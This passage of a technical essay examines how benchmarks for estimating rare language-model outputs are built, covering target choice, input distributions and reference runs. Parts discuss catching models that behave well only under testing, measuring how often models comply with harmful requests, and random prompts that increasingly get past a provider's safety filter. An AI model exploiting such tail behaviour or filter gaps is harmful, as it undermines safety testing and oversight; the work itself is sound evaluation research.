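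ln(1/p) = sum over positions of KL(R_i ‖ D_i) + dependence between positions,

where R_i and D_i are the distributions of the token at position i. The share of ln(1/p) that comes from the sum shows how far single tokens, taken one position at a time, explain the event. For the fixed-token target the share is 100%, because four positions contribute ln(100) each and 4 × ln(100) = ln(10^8). For the matching and scattered targets it is zero. A high share should favour ITGIS, whose sampling distribution also treats positions separately.

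This measure needs many triggering inputs. With only five, nearly every position would appear to favour the few tokens that happened to occur there, and the share would be far too high. The measure is therefore practical for the more common targets in the band, or for a few rare targets that get extra sampling.

Grouping targets by whether one of the competing estimators fails on them is circular. Suppose two equally good estimators each return zero on 30 of 100 targets, independently and purely by chance, and the tester calls a target hard whenever the first estimator returns zero. The first estimator then fails on all 30 hard targets, and the second fails on about 9. On the 70 easy targets, the first never fails and the second fails on about 21. The grouping alone makes the second estimator look far better on hard targets and the first look better on easy ones.

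Rerunning the first estimator with new random numbers would remove the effect of luck, but the group would still consist of targets that are hard for that estimator in particular. An estimator outside the comparison can define the groups more fairly, though it may share weaknesses with one of the estimators being compared. For example, ITGIS and MHIS both rely on gradients of the target's logit, so the targets on which another gradient-based method fails would tend to be hard for them but not for QLD.

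### The Iterative Unalignment events

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, drew targets by decade and also varied the kind of event. They study a model's random completions of a fixed prompt, rather than random inputs. Their 319 events, counting each combination of model, length and condition separately, fall into three families:

- **Token Presence** (246 events): a given token appears at least once in the generated text.
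- **Compositional Token Presence** (10 events): three given tokens all appear, either in a set order (5 events) or in any order (5 events).
- **Profanity Classifier** (63 events): a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each token gives the text a profanity score above a cutoff.

The models are GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. For Token Presence on GPT-2, Yang and colleagues picked ten tokens at random from each of the six decades between 10^-9 and 10^-3, separately for texts of 10, 30 and 50 tokens. For Gemma-2, they used 66 tokens, with 8 to 12 from each decade, and only texts of 10 tokens.

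Their method, Iterative Unalignment, is a form of importance sampling. It makes small changes to the model's weights until the altered model produces the event often, then samples from it and reweights the results. Training raises a smooth stand-in for the event, such as the average log-probability of the target token at each step. A penalty limits how far the altered model's next-token probabilities move from the original model's, and it gets stronger when the importance weights become too uneven. Training uses 300 rounds of 128 texts for each Token Presence event.

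#### Reference probabilities without hits

Counting how often the target appears would have made this suite impossible, because measuring a probability of 10^-9 to within 10% takes about 10^11 texts. For Token Presence, Yang and colleagues instead add up the probability the model assigns to the target token at each step, stopping if the token appears. The average of this sum over ordinary texts equals the event's probability exactly, because the token can first appear at only one step. Every text contributes to the estimate, even if it never contains the token, and the same texts work for every token in the vocabulary.

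Averaging the model's probabilities over 1,024,000 texts gives a relative standard error of 1.32% for the rarest Gemma-2 token, which has a probability of 1.08 × 10^-9. Counting hits to the same precision would take about 5 trillion texts. Averaging probabilities doesn't help in Wu and Hilton's setting, where the model always gives its top choice, so each input either triggers the target or does not.

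The shortcut outperforms the method under test. For the rarest 50-token event on GPT-2, the reference has a relative standard error of 0.74%. If it used only 38,528 texts, the number that Iterative Unalignment uses for training plus one small estimate, its error would still be only about 4%. Yang and colleagues deliberately withhold the shortcut from all the competing methods because they use tokens as a proxy for events that have no such formula. That is reasonable, but it means the suite tests methods on a problem with a known easy solution.

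The reference probabilities for the other families are less precise. Those for the compositional events come from a similar sum, but it contributes only after the other required tokens have appeared, and the relative standard error reaches 9% for an event at 3.7 × 10^-6. For the profanity events, Yang and colleagues count hits in 512,000 texts. The rarest event has a probability of 6.3 × 10^-5, which corresponds to 32 hits and a relative standard error of 18%. Only Token Presence therefore reaches probabilities low enough to require special estimators.

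#### The 95th-percentile log error

Yang and colleagues repeat each estimate many times and record |log10(estimate/truth)|, the number of orders of magnitude between the two. A method's score is the 95th percentile of these errors. A score of 1 means that 95% of runs came within a factor of ten of the truth, in either direction. A run that returns zero has an infinite error, so a method that returns zero more than 5% of the time has an infinite score.

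They chose this over relative squared error, in which the penalty for an underestimate is at most 1 while the penalty for an estimate 100 times too high is 9,801. In one of their trials, the token "TheNitrome", with a probability of about 10^-10, had the worst estimates of any token shown but the largest improvement over naive sampling in relative squared error. The estimates were mostly far too low, and relative squared error barely penalizes underestimates.

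The percentile measures how reliable one method is on one event, whereas Wu and Hilton's average loss uses a single estimate per target. Computing the percentile requires many samples. After training, Yang and colleagues sampled 64,000 texts for each combination of event and method, enough for 500 estimates of 128 texts each.

#### Results by rarity and by kind

On the 60 GPT-2 tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, Iterative Unalignment has a 95th-percentile log error of 1.17, or a factor of about 15, with 128 texts per estimate. The error stays roughly stable from one decade of probability to the next, but the gain over naive sampling grows steeply as events get rarer. To reach a log error of 1 on 10-token texts for events between 10^-8 and 10^-7, the method needs 349 texts on average, while naive sampling needs 87 million. In the rarest decade, the gain exceeds a factor of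 a million at all three text lengths. These figures leave out training. With training included, the gain for events between 10^-8 and 10^-7 is a factor of about 950 to 1,750, depending on text length.

Most of this growth comes from the naive-sampling baseline. Naive sampling reaches a log error of 1 once it has a 95% chance of seeing the event, which takes about 3/p texts. It therefore needs ten times as many texts for each tenfold drop in p, and a method that needed the same number at every p would show a tenfold larger gain each time. A tester who wants to know whether rarer events are harder for a method should look at the method's own error or sample count.

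By that measure, the kind of event can matter more than its rarity. The table compares events on GPT-2 with the same three tokens in 10-token texts.

| Tokens | Condition | Probability | Texts needed for a log error of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the, was, village | In order | 5.75 × 10^-6 | 512 |
| the, was, village | Any order | 8.06 × 10^-5 | 640 |
| the, was, connect | In order | 1.25 × 10^-6 | 1,152 |
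| the, was, connect | Any order | 3.72 × 10^-6 | 4,096 |

In both pairs, the more common event needs more texts. Yang and colleagues explain that allowing any order adds ways for the event to happen, which raises its probability but also gives the altered model more kinds of text to cover. Single tokens with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7 are much rarer than any of these four events, yet they need only 349 texts on average.

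Five events of each compositional kind are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that an average over all 319 events would be hard to interpret, because the three families cover different ranges of probability. A comparison of the rarest events with the most common would mostly compare single tokens with profanity scores.

### Rare tokens are unusual tokens

Even within Token Presence, rarity is confounded with the kind of token. Yang and colleagues publish their complete list of targets, so this is easy to check. The table shows the 60 tokens for 10-token texts on GPT-2, which were sorted by hand. Capitalized forms count as words, but names do not.

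| Probability | English words | Numbers | Other | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | externalToEVA, RandomRedditor, teasp |
| 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1 | 0 | 9 | soDeliveryDate, unfocusedRange, Thumbnail |
| 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | SolidGoldMagikarp, 797, Database |
| 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | iminary, 388, employment |
| 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | Harbaugh, ingredient, boost |
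| 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 7 | 0 | 3 | ria, promise, desired |

The rarest decade consists of pieces of computer code, usernames, Japanese characters and truncated words such as "teasp", with no ordinary words. The 30-token list is similar, with "GoldMagikarp" and "rawdownload" among its rarest targets and "Baby", "couch" and "Energy" among its most common.

A trend across these decades could therefore reflect rarity, the type of token, or both. An ordinary word such as "ingredient" fits some contexts much better than others, so a good sampling distribution has to favor those contexts in the right proportions. A token such as "externalToEVA" may be about equally out of place everywhere, which could make it easier to handle despite its rarity. If so, the error might be stable across decades because rarity raises it while the change in token type lowers it.

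The odd tokens may also be less varied than their number suggests. Six of the ten rarest have probabilities between 1.41 × 10^-9 and 1.47 × 10^-9, which suggests that GPT-2 hardly distinguishes between them. If so, they are closer to one repeated test than to six separate tests.

The same problem affects a smaller comparison in the paper. Yang and colleagues ran the Markov-chain method of Dorman and colleagues on five tokens, each from a different decade. It gave usable estimates for "mere" and "atten" but found no hits for "iminary", "sembly" and "soDeliveryDate". Rarity is a plausible explanation, since the expected number of occurrences of "iminary" in 128,000 ordinary texts is only 0.2. But with one token per decade, and only one ordinary word among the five, we can't tell whether the difference is due to rarity or token type.

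Testers could partly avoid this problem with Gemma-2. Of its 12 tokens with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, seven are ordinary English words, including "decoration", "utilized" and "sweats", which are rare only because the model seldom produces them in the first ten tokens of a story. Testers could compare these with words the model produces more often, such as "librarian" and "whimsical", to vary rarity while keeping the type of token fixed.

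Changing the length of the text keeps the token fixed, but the resulting probabilities cover too small a range. "RandomRedditor" appears in all three GPT-2 lists, and its probability rises only from 1.4 × 10^-9 in 10-token texts to 5.4 × 10^-9 in 50-token texts. Longer texts also make importance sampling harder regardless of the token's probability, because every generated token adds another factor to the weights.

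### Phrases from real text

Another way to avoid odd vocabulary entries is to take the targets from existing text. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, collected 7,647 phrases of one to six consecutive words from the English texts of MECO, a corpus for eye-tracking research. The phrases are one to ten tokens long. The task is to estimate how often each phrase occurs in text that GPT-2 generates.

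Their estimator extends the idea behind Yang and colleagues' reference probabilities from single tokens to phrases. At each point in a generated text, it computes the probability that the model would write the whole phrase next, then adds up these probabilities. This takes extra model evaluations for each token of the phrase, so Re and colleagues count the estimator as using L + 1 times the compute of ordinary sampling for a phrase of L tokens. Ignoring the extra compute would bias the comparison in the estimator's favor, most of all for the longest phrases.

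Because the list comes from outside the model, some phrases may be too rare to measure. Re and colleagues generated 4 million texts to find the variance of ordinary sampling and a separate 2 million to measure each phrase's frequency. Their main comparison covers the 3,700 phrases (48% of the list) that they could estimate with a relative standard error of at most 2. To study how gain relates to rarity, they kept the 2,831 phrases (37%) with at least 25 expected occurrences in the 2 million texts.

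Measuring frequency on separate texts is good practice because a phrase that is common in one set by chance cannot then affect both axes of the plot. The median variance is 1.24% of that of ordinary sampling for the same compute, but this figure covers only the 3,700 phrases that passed the filters, not the other 3,947. Re and colleagues find the largest gains on rare phrases, so the median over the full list might be even lower, but the comparison cannot confirm this. Phrases of seven or more tokens never occurred in the 4 million texts, so there is no measured variance to compare with.

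Results by length are more complete because they include phrases that ordinary sampling never finds. With 4,000 texts, the estimator reaches a relative standard error of 50% or less on at least 90% of phrases in every length group from four tokens up, while ordinary sampling almost never does on phrases that long. Over all lengths, the estimator reaches that precision on 96.5% of phrases and ordinary sampling on 19.0%.

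Longer phrases tend to be rarer, so length is again confounded with rarity, but here the tester can separate the two by comparing phrases of the same length. For example, phrases of three words and four tokens include both set expressions and unusual combinations, so their frequencies differ. If the gain still grows with rarity within such a group, length cannot be the reason. A pool of thousands of phrases makes this comparison possible, whereas ten tokens per decade leave almost nothing to compare once the tester also sorts them by type.

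### Drawing by stratum

These considerations favour a stratified design, in which the tester first divides the eligible targets into groups and then draws from each group separately. Dividing Wu and Hilton's band into four decades of probability and two kinds of token (ordinary words and everything else) would give eight strata. A sample of 256 targets would then provide 32 per stratum and require the same amount of computation as before.

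The tester should count the eligible tokens in each stratum and publish the counts before running any estimator. If a stratum has only 12 tokens, all 12 go into the test, as the hexadecimal tokens did. If the band contains no ordinary words, the counts will show it, and readers won't mistake a result about odd tokens for one about rare tokens in general.

Each method and the constant then get an average loss for each stratum. In the invented cell of ten tokens, the best constant under the uniform rule is 3.7 × 10^-7, and its losses from the rarest decade to the most common are 3.82, 1.59, 0.02 and 5.01. Its loss in the third decade is low only because the tokens there have probabilities close to 3.7 × 10^-7. Within a stratum, it is therefore more useful to compare the methods with each other, and the constant serves as a baseline only for the cell as a whole.

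An overall figure is the weighted average

overall loss = w_1 × L_1 + w_2 × L_2 + … + w_k × L_k,

where L_h is the average loss in stratum h and the weights add up to 1. Weighting each stratum by its share of the eligible tokens gives the same expected result as a uniform draw. Equal weights for the decades give the second rule, and weighting each stratum by the total probability of its tokens gives the third. One stratified sample can therefore produce all three averages, which for method A in the invented cell are 2.04, 1.60 and 0.54.

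If the tester also uses Wu and Hilton's fitted transformation, the fit should minimize the same weighted loss. Otherwise it will give the most weight to the strata the tester sampled most heavily, and the final average will weight the targets differently. The weights should be fixed in advance, because someone who sets them after seeing the results can often determine which method wins. In the invented cell, method A has the lower loss in the two more common decades and method B in the two rarer ones. Someone concerned only with outputs whose probability is near one in a billion would put all the weight on the rarest decade, where B leads by 1.8 to 3.0.

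## Choosing the input distributions

The same token might be a model's top choice for one in a thousand strings of Python code and one in a trillion strings of Spanish. The input distribution therefore determines which tokens fall inside the probability band, and also how the inputs that trigger them are arranged.

### The eight distributions in the testbed

Wu and Hilton fill each position of an input separately. For most positions, they draw a token from those that fit a rule, such as containing only capital letters or punctuation, weighted by how often each occurs in a certain kind of text. The remaining positions hold fixed tokens.

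| Name | Length in tokens | Permitted tokens | Source of the weights | Fixed part | Excerpt from an example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hex | 33 | Hexadecimal characters only | Random hexadecimal strings | None | `aa5acbf6aad46881` |
| camel | 33 | A capital letter, then lower-case letters | Python code | None | `LayoutCredServicesVirtual` |
| colon | 34 | Any | Python code | Ends with a colon | `self(def')",:` |
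| if | 34 | Any | Python code | Starts with "if" | `if: else,-post` |
| caps | 21 | Capital letters or punctuation | English text | Starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and a quotation mark | `ESOTTULEBOV., WR!!` |
| english | 26 | Whole words or word beginnings, and punctuation | English text | None | `is invent School not found` |
| spanish | 25 | Letters and spaces | Spanish text | None | `lo no bu dees cr social` |
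| icl | 29 | Words that start with a given letter | English text | Nine letters and every "for" | `A for American R for Return` |

The name icl stands for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. The nine fixed letters in the prompt spell "ARCTHEORY". A tenth letter is uniformly random, and the prompt ends after the "for" that follows it, so the model has to supply a word.

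The distributions differ widely in how much of the input is random. In icl, only ten of the 29 positions vary (nine words and the last letter). Hexadecimal inputs vary at every position but use a narrow set of tokens. The printed example has 40 characters of four bits each, or about 160 bits of randomness. Even a target with probability 10^-9, or about 2^-30, would therefore occur on roughly 2^130 different hexadecimal inputs.

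The distributions also differ in the last token, from which the model makes its prediction. In english, a single word in that position could be enough to make a target likely, as "Los" does for "Angeles". In colon and icl, the last token never changes, so any differences in the prediction have to come from earlier tokens.

All eight distributions have independent positions and short inputs. None of them tests a coherent sentence or a prompt of several hundred tokens.

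### Why the positions are independent

ITGIS needs independent positions for its definition. It takes the list of token probabilities p_i at each position i and reweights it:

q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) × exp(s_i(x_i)/T).

Here s_i(x_i) is the score of token x_i, based on the average gradient of the target's logit, and T is a temperature that controls how much weight the scores get. Separate lists for each position describe the whole distribution only if the positions are independent.

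Independent token positions simplify MHIS but are not required. Whether MHIS accepts a replacement token depends on the ratio of the new input's probability to the old input's. When positions are independent, this equals the ratio of the new token's probability to the old token's. In ordinary text, changing a token also changes the probability of every token after it, so the ratio must account for those tokens too.

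When input tokens are drawn independently, the measured probabilities can be far from those under natural prompts. Suppose that "United" and "States" each make up one token in 2,000. Independent draws produce "United States" at a given position once in 4 million inputs. If "States" follows "United" half the time in real text, the phrase appears there once in 4,000 inputs, a thousand times as often. An output that depends on the phrase would also be about a thousand times as common in real text.

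The choice of input distribution matters for one of the uses that Wu and Hilton have in mind, catching a model that behaves well only during testing. They suggest a distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything the model could meet in deployment. If a language model generates the inputs and gives each token of an ordinary 30-token sentence a probability of about 1/16, the whole sentence has a probability of about 10^-36. If the tokens are drawn independently and each has a probability of about 1/1,000, the sentence has a probability of about 10^-90. A dangerous behaviour that many such sentences trigger might be common enough to estimate under the language model's distribution but far too rare under independent draws.

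### What a generative model would require

Wu and Hilton suggest using the output of a separate generative model as the input distribution and adapting the estimators to it. They leave the details open, but the changes each estimator would need follow from its definition.

QLD, GLD and GA-AMLS would run unchanged on natural prompts, but they could be less accurate. Natural prompts fall into topics, and QLD would combine, for example, part of the activation from a cooking prompt with the rest of the activation from a computer program. If the two parts differ systematically between topics, many of the combined vectors would be unlike any activation the model produces.

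ITGIS would need a new definition. A natural one multiplies the generator's next-token probabilities by exp(s_i/T) at each step, rescales them to sum to one, and draws the next token from the result. The probability of every input is then known under both distributions, so the importance weights are exact. Sampling each token independently and using the weights to correct for correlations between tokens would fail badly on fluent text, because almost all the samples would be gibberish with negligible weight.

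MHIS needs less than one might expect. Its sampling distribution is

q(x) = p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z,

where M_t(x) is the target's logit and Z is a normalizing constant. The weight p(x)/q(x) is therefore Z × exp(−M_t(x)/T), in which the input's own probability has cancelled out. MHIS needs input probabilities only to steer its random walk.

A generator could supply those probabilities, but changing one token at a time works poorly in fluent text. To get from "Los Angeles" to "New York", the walk has to pass through "New Angeles" or "Los York", both of which it would usually reject. Dorman and colleagues, in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a different kind of step for completions, known as transition path sampling. They cut the text at a random point and let the model rewrite everything after it. Applied to prompts of fixed length, this gives an acceptance probability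 of

min(1, exp((M_t(x′) − M_t(x))/T)),

where x is the old prompt and x′ the new one. The generator's probabilities cancel here too, so the method would work even with a generator that doesn't reveal them. The drawback is that every rewrite replaces the end of the prompt, often the part that matters most for the next token. Dorman and colleagues suggest models that can fill in the middle of a text as a remedy for a related problem, that their walks rarely change the beginning of a completion.

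The reference run would also take more compute. If the generator is as large as the tested model, generating 4.3 billion prompts takes about as much compute as running the tested model on them, so the total roughly doubles.

### Which distributions favoured which method

The table shows Wu and Hilton's published losses, averaged over the three models. The last column gives the number of models for which MHIS had a lower loss than ITGIS.

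| Distribution | Best constant | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS | MHIS ahead of ITGIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hex | 2.65 | 2.40 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 3 of 3 |
| camel | 2.47 | 2.26 | 1.74 | 2.13 | 0 of 3 |
| colon | 2.90 | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.37 | 3 of 3 |
| if | 2.50 | 1.63 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 1 of 3 |
| caps | 2.63 | 2.28 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 2 of 3 |
| english | 2.24 | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1 of 3 |
| spanish | 2.60 | 1.63 | 1.47 | 2.22 | 0 of 3 |
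| icl | 2.56 | 2.33 | 1.58 | 0.94 | 2 of 3 |

Wu and Hilton note that hex and icl favour MHIS, while spanish heavily favours ITGIS. Each method is ahead in 12 of the 24 cells, so a tester could have made either one the clear winner by choosing different distributions. Importance sampling's advantage over QLD is also uneven, since QLD beats at least one of the two importance-sampling methods in 10 of the 24 cells and beats MHIS on spanish at every model size. How many of these differences exceed what chance would produce depends on the number of targets and distributions.

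The caps, if and icl results follow the trend with model size, with ITGIS ahead on the one-layer model and MHIS ahead on the four-layer model. The english results go the other way. Wu and Hilton explain the trend but not the differences between distributions, so what follows is conjecture.

For icl, the random last letter may explain why ITGIS trails MHIS. Suppose the target is "crack". A model that copies from its prompt is more likely to output this word if "C for crack" appears earlier and the last letter is also C. The earlier "crack" therefore raises the target's probability only in the 1 in 26 prompts that end in C, so the average gradient that ITGIS relies on is small. MHIS works with one complete prompt at a time and gets the full gradient once the last letter is C. This would also fit the one-layer result, where ITGIS wins by 0.80 to 1.23, because this kind of copying generally takes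 at least two layers of attention. A tester could check this by fixing the last letter, which should let ITGIS catch up if the conjecture is right.

The chosen temperatures also suggest that the scores were of little use to ITGIS on hex and icl in the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures from 0.2 to 5 for each cell and kept the best. Higher temperatures keep a method closer to ordinary sampling, and ITGIS did best with the two highest available, 5.00 on hex and 3.34 on icl. Even then, its loss in both cells is only 7% to 8% below the constant's.

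MHIS shows a similar pattern. Its average loss is 2.04 in the nine cells with a temperature of 2.24 or more, which include all the spanish and camel cells, and 1.27 in the other fifteen. Perhaps its random walks get stuck on these inputs when the pull towards the target is strong, so only a weak pull gives usable estimates. The published figures can't confirm this, but a tester could start several walks from different inputs and check whether they agree.

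### The development and test halves

To guard against overfitting, Wu and Hilton ran their methods on only four distributions during development (hex, camel, colon and if). They finalized the methods before testing them on the other four (caps, english, spanish and icl) and report qualitatively the same results on both sets. The average losses largely support this.

| Model | Half | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
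| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer | Development | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.47 |
| | Test | 1.75 | 1.34 | 1.62 |
| Two layers | Development | 2.25 | 1.98 | 1.68 |
| | Test | 1.94 | 1.41 | 1.63 |
| Four layers | Development | 2.29 | 2.09 | 1.62 |
| | Test | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.34 |

Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD in every row, and the losses are mostly lower on the test half, so there is no sign that the methods work only on the distributions used to develop them. But on the two-layer model, MHIS leads ITGIS by 0.30 on the development half and trails it by 0.21 on the test half.

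The development half consists of code and hexadecimal strings, while the test half consists mostly of words from human languages. This split is a demanding test of whether a method carries over to new material, but a difference in performance between the halves could come from the material rather than from overfitting.

The separation was also incomplete, because Wu and Hilton used the four test distributions to choose the methods' settings, though not to design the methods. They tuned the temperatures separately for each distribution, using 100 tokens more common than the targets, with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3. The fitted transformation also uses reference probabilities from each distribution.

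Publication weakened the split further. Parulekar and Liu reused all eight distributions and pooled the two halves in their target counts. Anyone who develops a method now can look up how earlier methods did on the test half and try variants until one does better.

The size of this effect depends on how many variants people try. Suppose ten variants are equally good and each one's average loss varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-scoring of the ten will look about 0.15 better than it is, and the best-scoring of a hundred about 0.25 better. Both errors are much larger than the 0.04 gap between ITGIS and MHIS on the two-layer model, but smaller than the gap of at least 0.40 between QLD and the better importance-sampling method on the test half.

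Drawing fresh targets from the same distributions would remove the part of the gain that comes from a lucky choice of targets. But only new distributions can reveal whether a method happens to suit these eight, for example because it assumes a tail shape that holds for them.

### Fixed prompts with random completions

Most other studies of rare outputs keep the prompt fixed and sample the model's response at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this, as do the studies by Dorman and colleagues and by Pernice and Aranguri, researchers at MIT and the company Goodfire. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses random prompts instead. The last two columns show the event probabilities at which direct sampling is expected to produce one hit and 25 hits.

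| Study | Source of randomness | Event | Direct samples for reference | One expected hit | 25 expected hits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs with independent positions | One token is the top choice | 4.3 billion per cell | 2.3 × 10^-10 | 5.8 × 10^-9 |
| Dorman and colleagues | Completions of a fixed prompt | Extreme readability score or text probability | About 4.2 million | 2.4 × 10^-7 | 6.0 × 10^-6 |
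| Pernice and Aranguri | Completions of a fixed prompt | Compliance with a harmful request | 100,000 per prompt | 10^-5 | 2.5 × 10^-4 |
| Angell and colleagues | Completions of a fixed prompt | A classifier judges the answer harmful | 10,000 per prompt | 10^-4 | 2.5 × 10^-3 |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts made from random numbers | Overlong or repetitive answer | Checks in four cases | Shown only on a chart | Shown only on a chart |

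With a fixed prompt c, the quantity to estimate is Pr[event | c], but if the prompt is also random, it is the average of Pr[event | c] over the prompt distribution, which a few prompts can dominate. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 produces the event 1% of the time and the rest produce it once in a billion. The overall probability is about 10^-6, but a tester who picks one prompt at random will almost certainly get 10^-9, however precisely they estimate the probability for that prompt.

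Under Wu and Hilton's argmax rule, Pr[event | c] is always zero or one, so all the uncertainty comes from the inputs. This rule misses harmful answers that appear only under sampling. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. Under the argmax rule, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. The rates for Qwen2.5-7B were 1.6% and 63.9%, so two models with the same rate under the argmax rule can have different rates under sampling.

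Angell and colleagues also find that harmless rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A result from one fixed prompt is therefore weak evidence about similar prompts. So they measure many requests and use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict the average and worst cases for new ones.

#### What the references can verify

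Angell and colleagues' estimator uses importance sampling from a model altered to make harmful answers more likely. They alter the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. The estimates use 1,000 samples per request, and the reference uses 10,000.

That ratio of ten makes it very hard to test rare events. The probability has to be below 5.1 × 10^-5 for naive sampling to have at most a 5% chance of a hit in 1,000 samples, but at least 2.5 × 10^-3 for the reference to have 25 expected hits, so no request can meet both conditions. If we instead require fewer than one expected naive hit and at least five expected reference hits, the usable range is 5 × 10^-4 to 10^-3. The study shows that the estimator needs fewer samples than direct sampling, but it can't show how accurate the estimates are for events much rarer than 10^-4.

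When a classifier defines the event, its mistakes add uncertainty. If a harmful answer has a probability of 10^-4 and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, about ten out of every eleven flagged answers are harmless. The classifier would make the same mistakes on the direct samples used for the reference, so the estimate and the reference could agree perfectly and both be about eleven times too high. Wu and Hilton's single-token events avoid this problem because they don't need a classifier.

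Pernice and Aranguri use a larger reference sample but set an easier test. They keep the requests that Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, never complied with in 100 attempts, and test whether an estimator can tell which of them the model complied with at least once in 100,000. They score the estimator by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a request the model complied with above one it didn't. Because only the ranking counts, estimates that are all a thousand times too high get the same score as correct ones. Chance also affects the labels, because a request with a true compliance probability of 10^-5 has a 37% chance of being refused in all 100,000 attempts.

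Dorman and colleagues work with a much smaller model, TinyStories-8M, which has about 8 million parameters and learned from children's stories. It continues the opening of a story about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. One event is an unusually high score on the automated readability index,

4.71 × characters per word + 0.5 × words per sentence − 21.43,

which estimates the reading age a text requires. The other is a completion to which the model itself gives an extremely high or low probability.

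Dorman and colleagues' random walks favour extreme scores, with ten settings of increasing strength in each direction, and a reweighting formula combines the results with ordinary samples. This method and direct sampling each generated about 400 million tokens. The equal token counts make the comparison fair, but there is no larger reference run to check the method in the far tail, where direct sampling found nothing. For that region, they compared estimates from the full walks with estimates from the first half of each walk. Some estimates changed by nearly as much as their own size, and they conclude that these are probably right to within an order of magnitude.

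They also tried four other prompts. On one of them, the method reached no further into the lower tail than direct sampling did, and they suspect the settings for the walks did not suit that prompt. Fixing the prompt doesn't remove the problem of choosing input distributions, because a method can do well on one prompt and badly on another.

### Random prompts from a second model

RareTrap, a method by Eshra and colleagues, requires only sending a model a prompt and reading the answer, so they could test two closed models as well as ten open ones. It builds each prompt from 200 normally distributed random numbers. A fixed formula turns these numbers into 40 points in the embedding space of a second model, the surrogate, and the token nearest to each point fills one position in the prompt. The tokens are correlated because all 40 positions depend on the same 200 numbers, but the prompt doesn't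 read like natural text.

RareTrap then looks for prompts that lead to answers that are at least 20,000 tokens long or extremely repetitive. Like GA-AMLS, it works in levels. It keeps the most extreme 10% of the prompts, slightly changes their random numbers to generate new ones, and repeats this until enough answers reach the threshold. The open models use argmax, so the prompt is their only source of randomness. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, add randomness by sampling their words.

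In the 42 evaluations, the input distribution strongly affected the result. Nemotron Nano 9B gave an overlong answer to 54.5% of the prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but to only 0.93% when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. With the surrogate unchanged, using a simpler way to turn random numbers into points in the formula reduced Nemotron's median answer length from the limit of 20,003 tokens to 592. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the probabilities as "controlled reference measures" and not as predictions for real use.

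Many of these events were not rare. In 16 of the 40 evaluations of open models, at least 20 of the first 200 prompts produced the event, so RareTrap stopped and reported the fraction that did. These cases do not test the estimation of small probabilities. The lowest estimate for an open model was 4.1 × 10^-4, and the lowest overall was 2.3 × 10^-4, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Eshra and colleagues checked four cases by direct sampling, and in each one the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these cases cover. Checking the estimate of 4.1 × 10^-4 to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 240,000 answers, compared with the 3,700 that RareTrap used.

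A closed service can also change the input distribution in ways the tester can't control. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts but only about 30% by the fourth level, so the estimate describes the model and its filter together.

### Building a new set

A new set of distributions should give each estimator the information it needs. Importance sampling needs the exact probability of whatever the tester randomizes, which need not be the text itself. The probability of a RareTrap prompt is hard to calculate because many sets of random numbers produce the same prompt, but the density of the 200 random numbers that generate it has a simple formula. An importance sampler that changes the distribution of those numbers would have exact weights.

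Each distribution also needs enough targets in the band. A trial run of 100 million inputs, about 2% of the full reference run, would produce a token with probability 10^-7 about ten times. Counting the tokens that appear at least that often gives a rough idea of whether 256 will qualify. If too few do, as happened with hex, the tester can change the distribution before starting the full run.

The distributions should then vary one feature at a time. In the current testbed, spanish and icl differ in language, structure, last token and number of random positions, so there is no way to tell which of these makes MHIS do better on one and ITGIS on the other. Correlation between tokens is the most important feature to add, and a simple model of word pairs can do it gradually. The first token comes from the overall token frequencies π. Each later token follows the pair frequencies P with probability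 λ and the overall frequencies otherwise, so an input's probability is

p(x) = π(x_1) × product over i ≥ 2 of [(1 − λ)π(x_i) + λP(x_i | x_(i−1))].

With λ = 0, this is an ordinary product distribution, and with λ = 1, every token depends on the one before. If π and P come from the same text and are consistent with each other, each token has the same probability at every position for any λ, so changing λ changes only the correlation between tokens. The exact probability of an input is easy to compute, and replacing one token affects at most two factors, so MHIS would need little modification. ITGIS would need the step-by-step version described above.

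Combining two values of λ with two input lengths and a fixed or random last token gives eight distributions, the same number Wu and Hilton used. If raising λ improves MHIS relative to ITGIS for every combination of length and last token, correlation is probably the reason. A few prompts from a full generative model could then show whether the results hold for realistic text.

Some of the distributions should stay secret until developers have submitted their final methods and tuning procedures. The secret distributions should have the same mix of features as the public ones, so that a drop in performance on them is evidence of overfitting. The organizers could publish a cryptographic hash of the specifications at the start to prove that they didn't change the secret distributions after seeing the submissions. These distributions become public once the results are released, so the next comparison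 needs new ones.

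## Choices that favour one estimator over another

Some design choices hide one estimator's errors more than another's, so a tester can measure thousands of targets precisely and still rank the estimators wrongly. Published experiments show some of these effects. Others follow from how the testbed works, but nobody has measured them.

### No targets below the band

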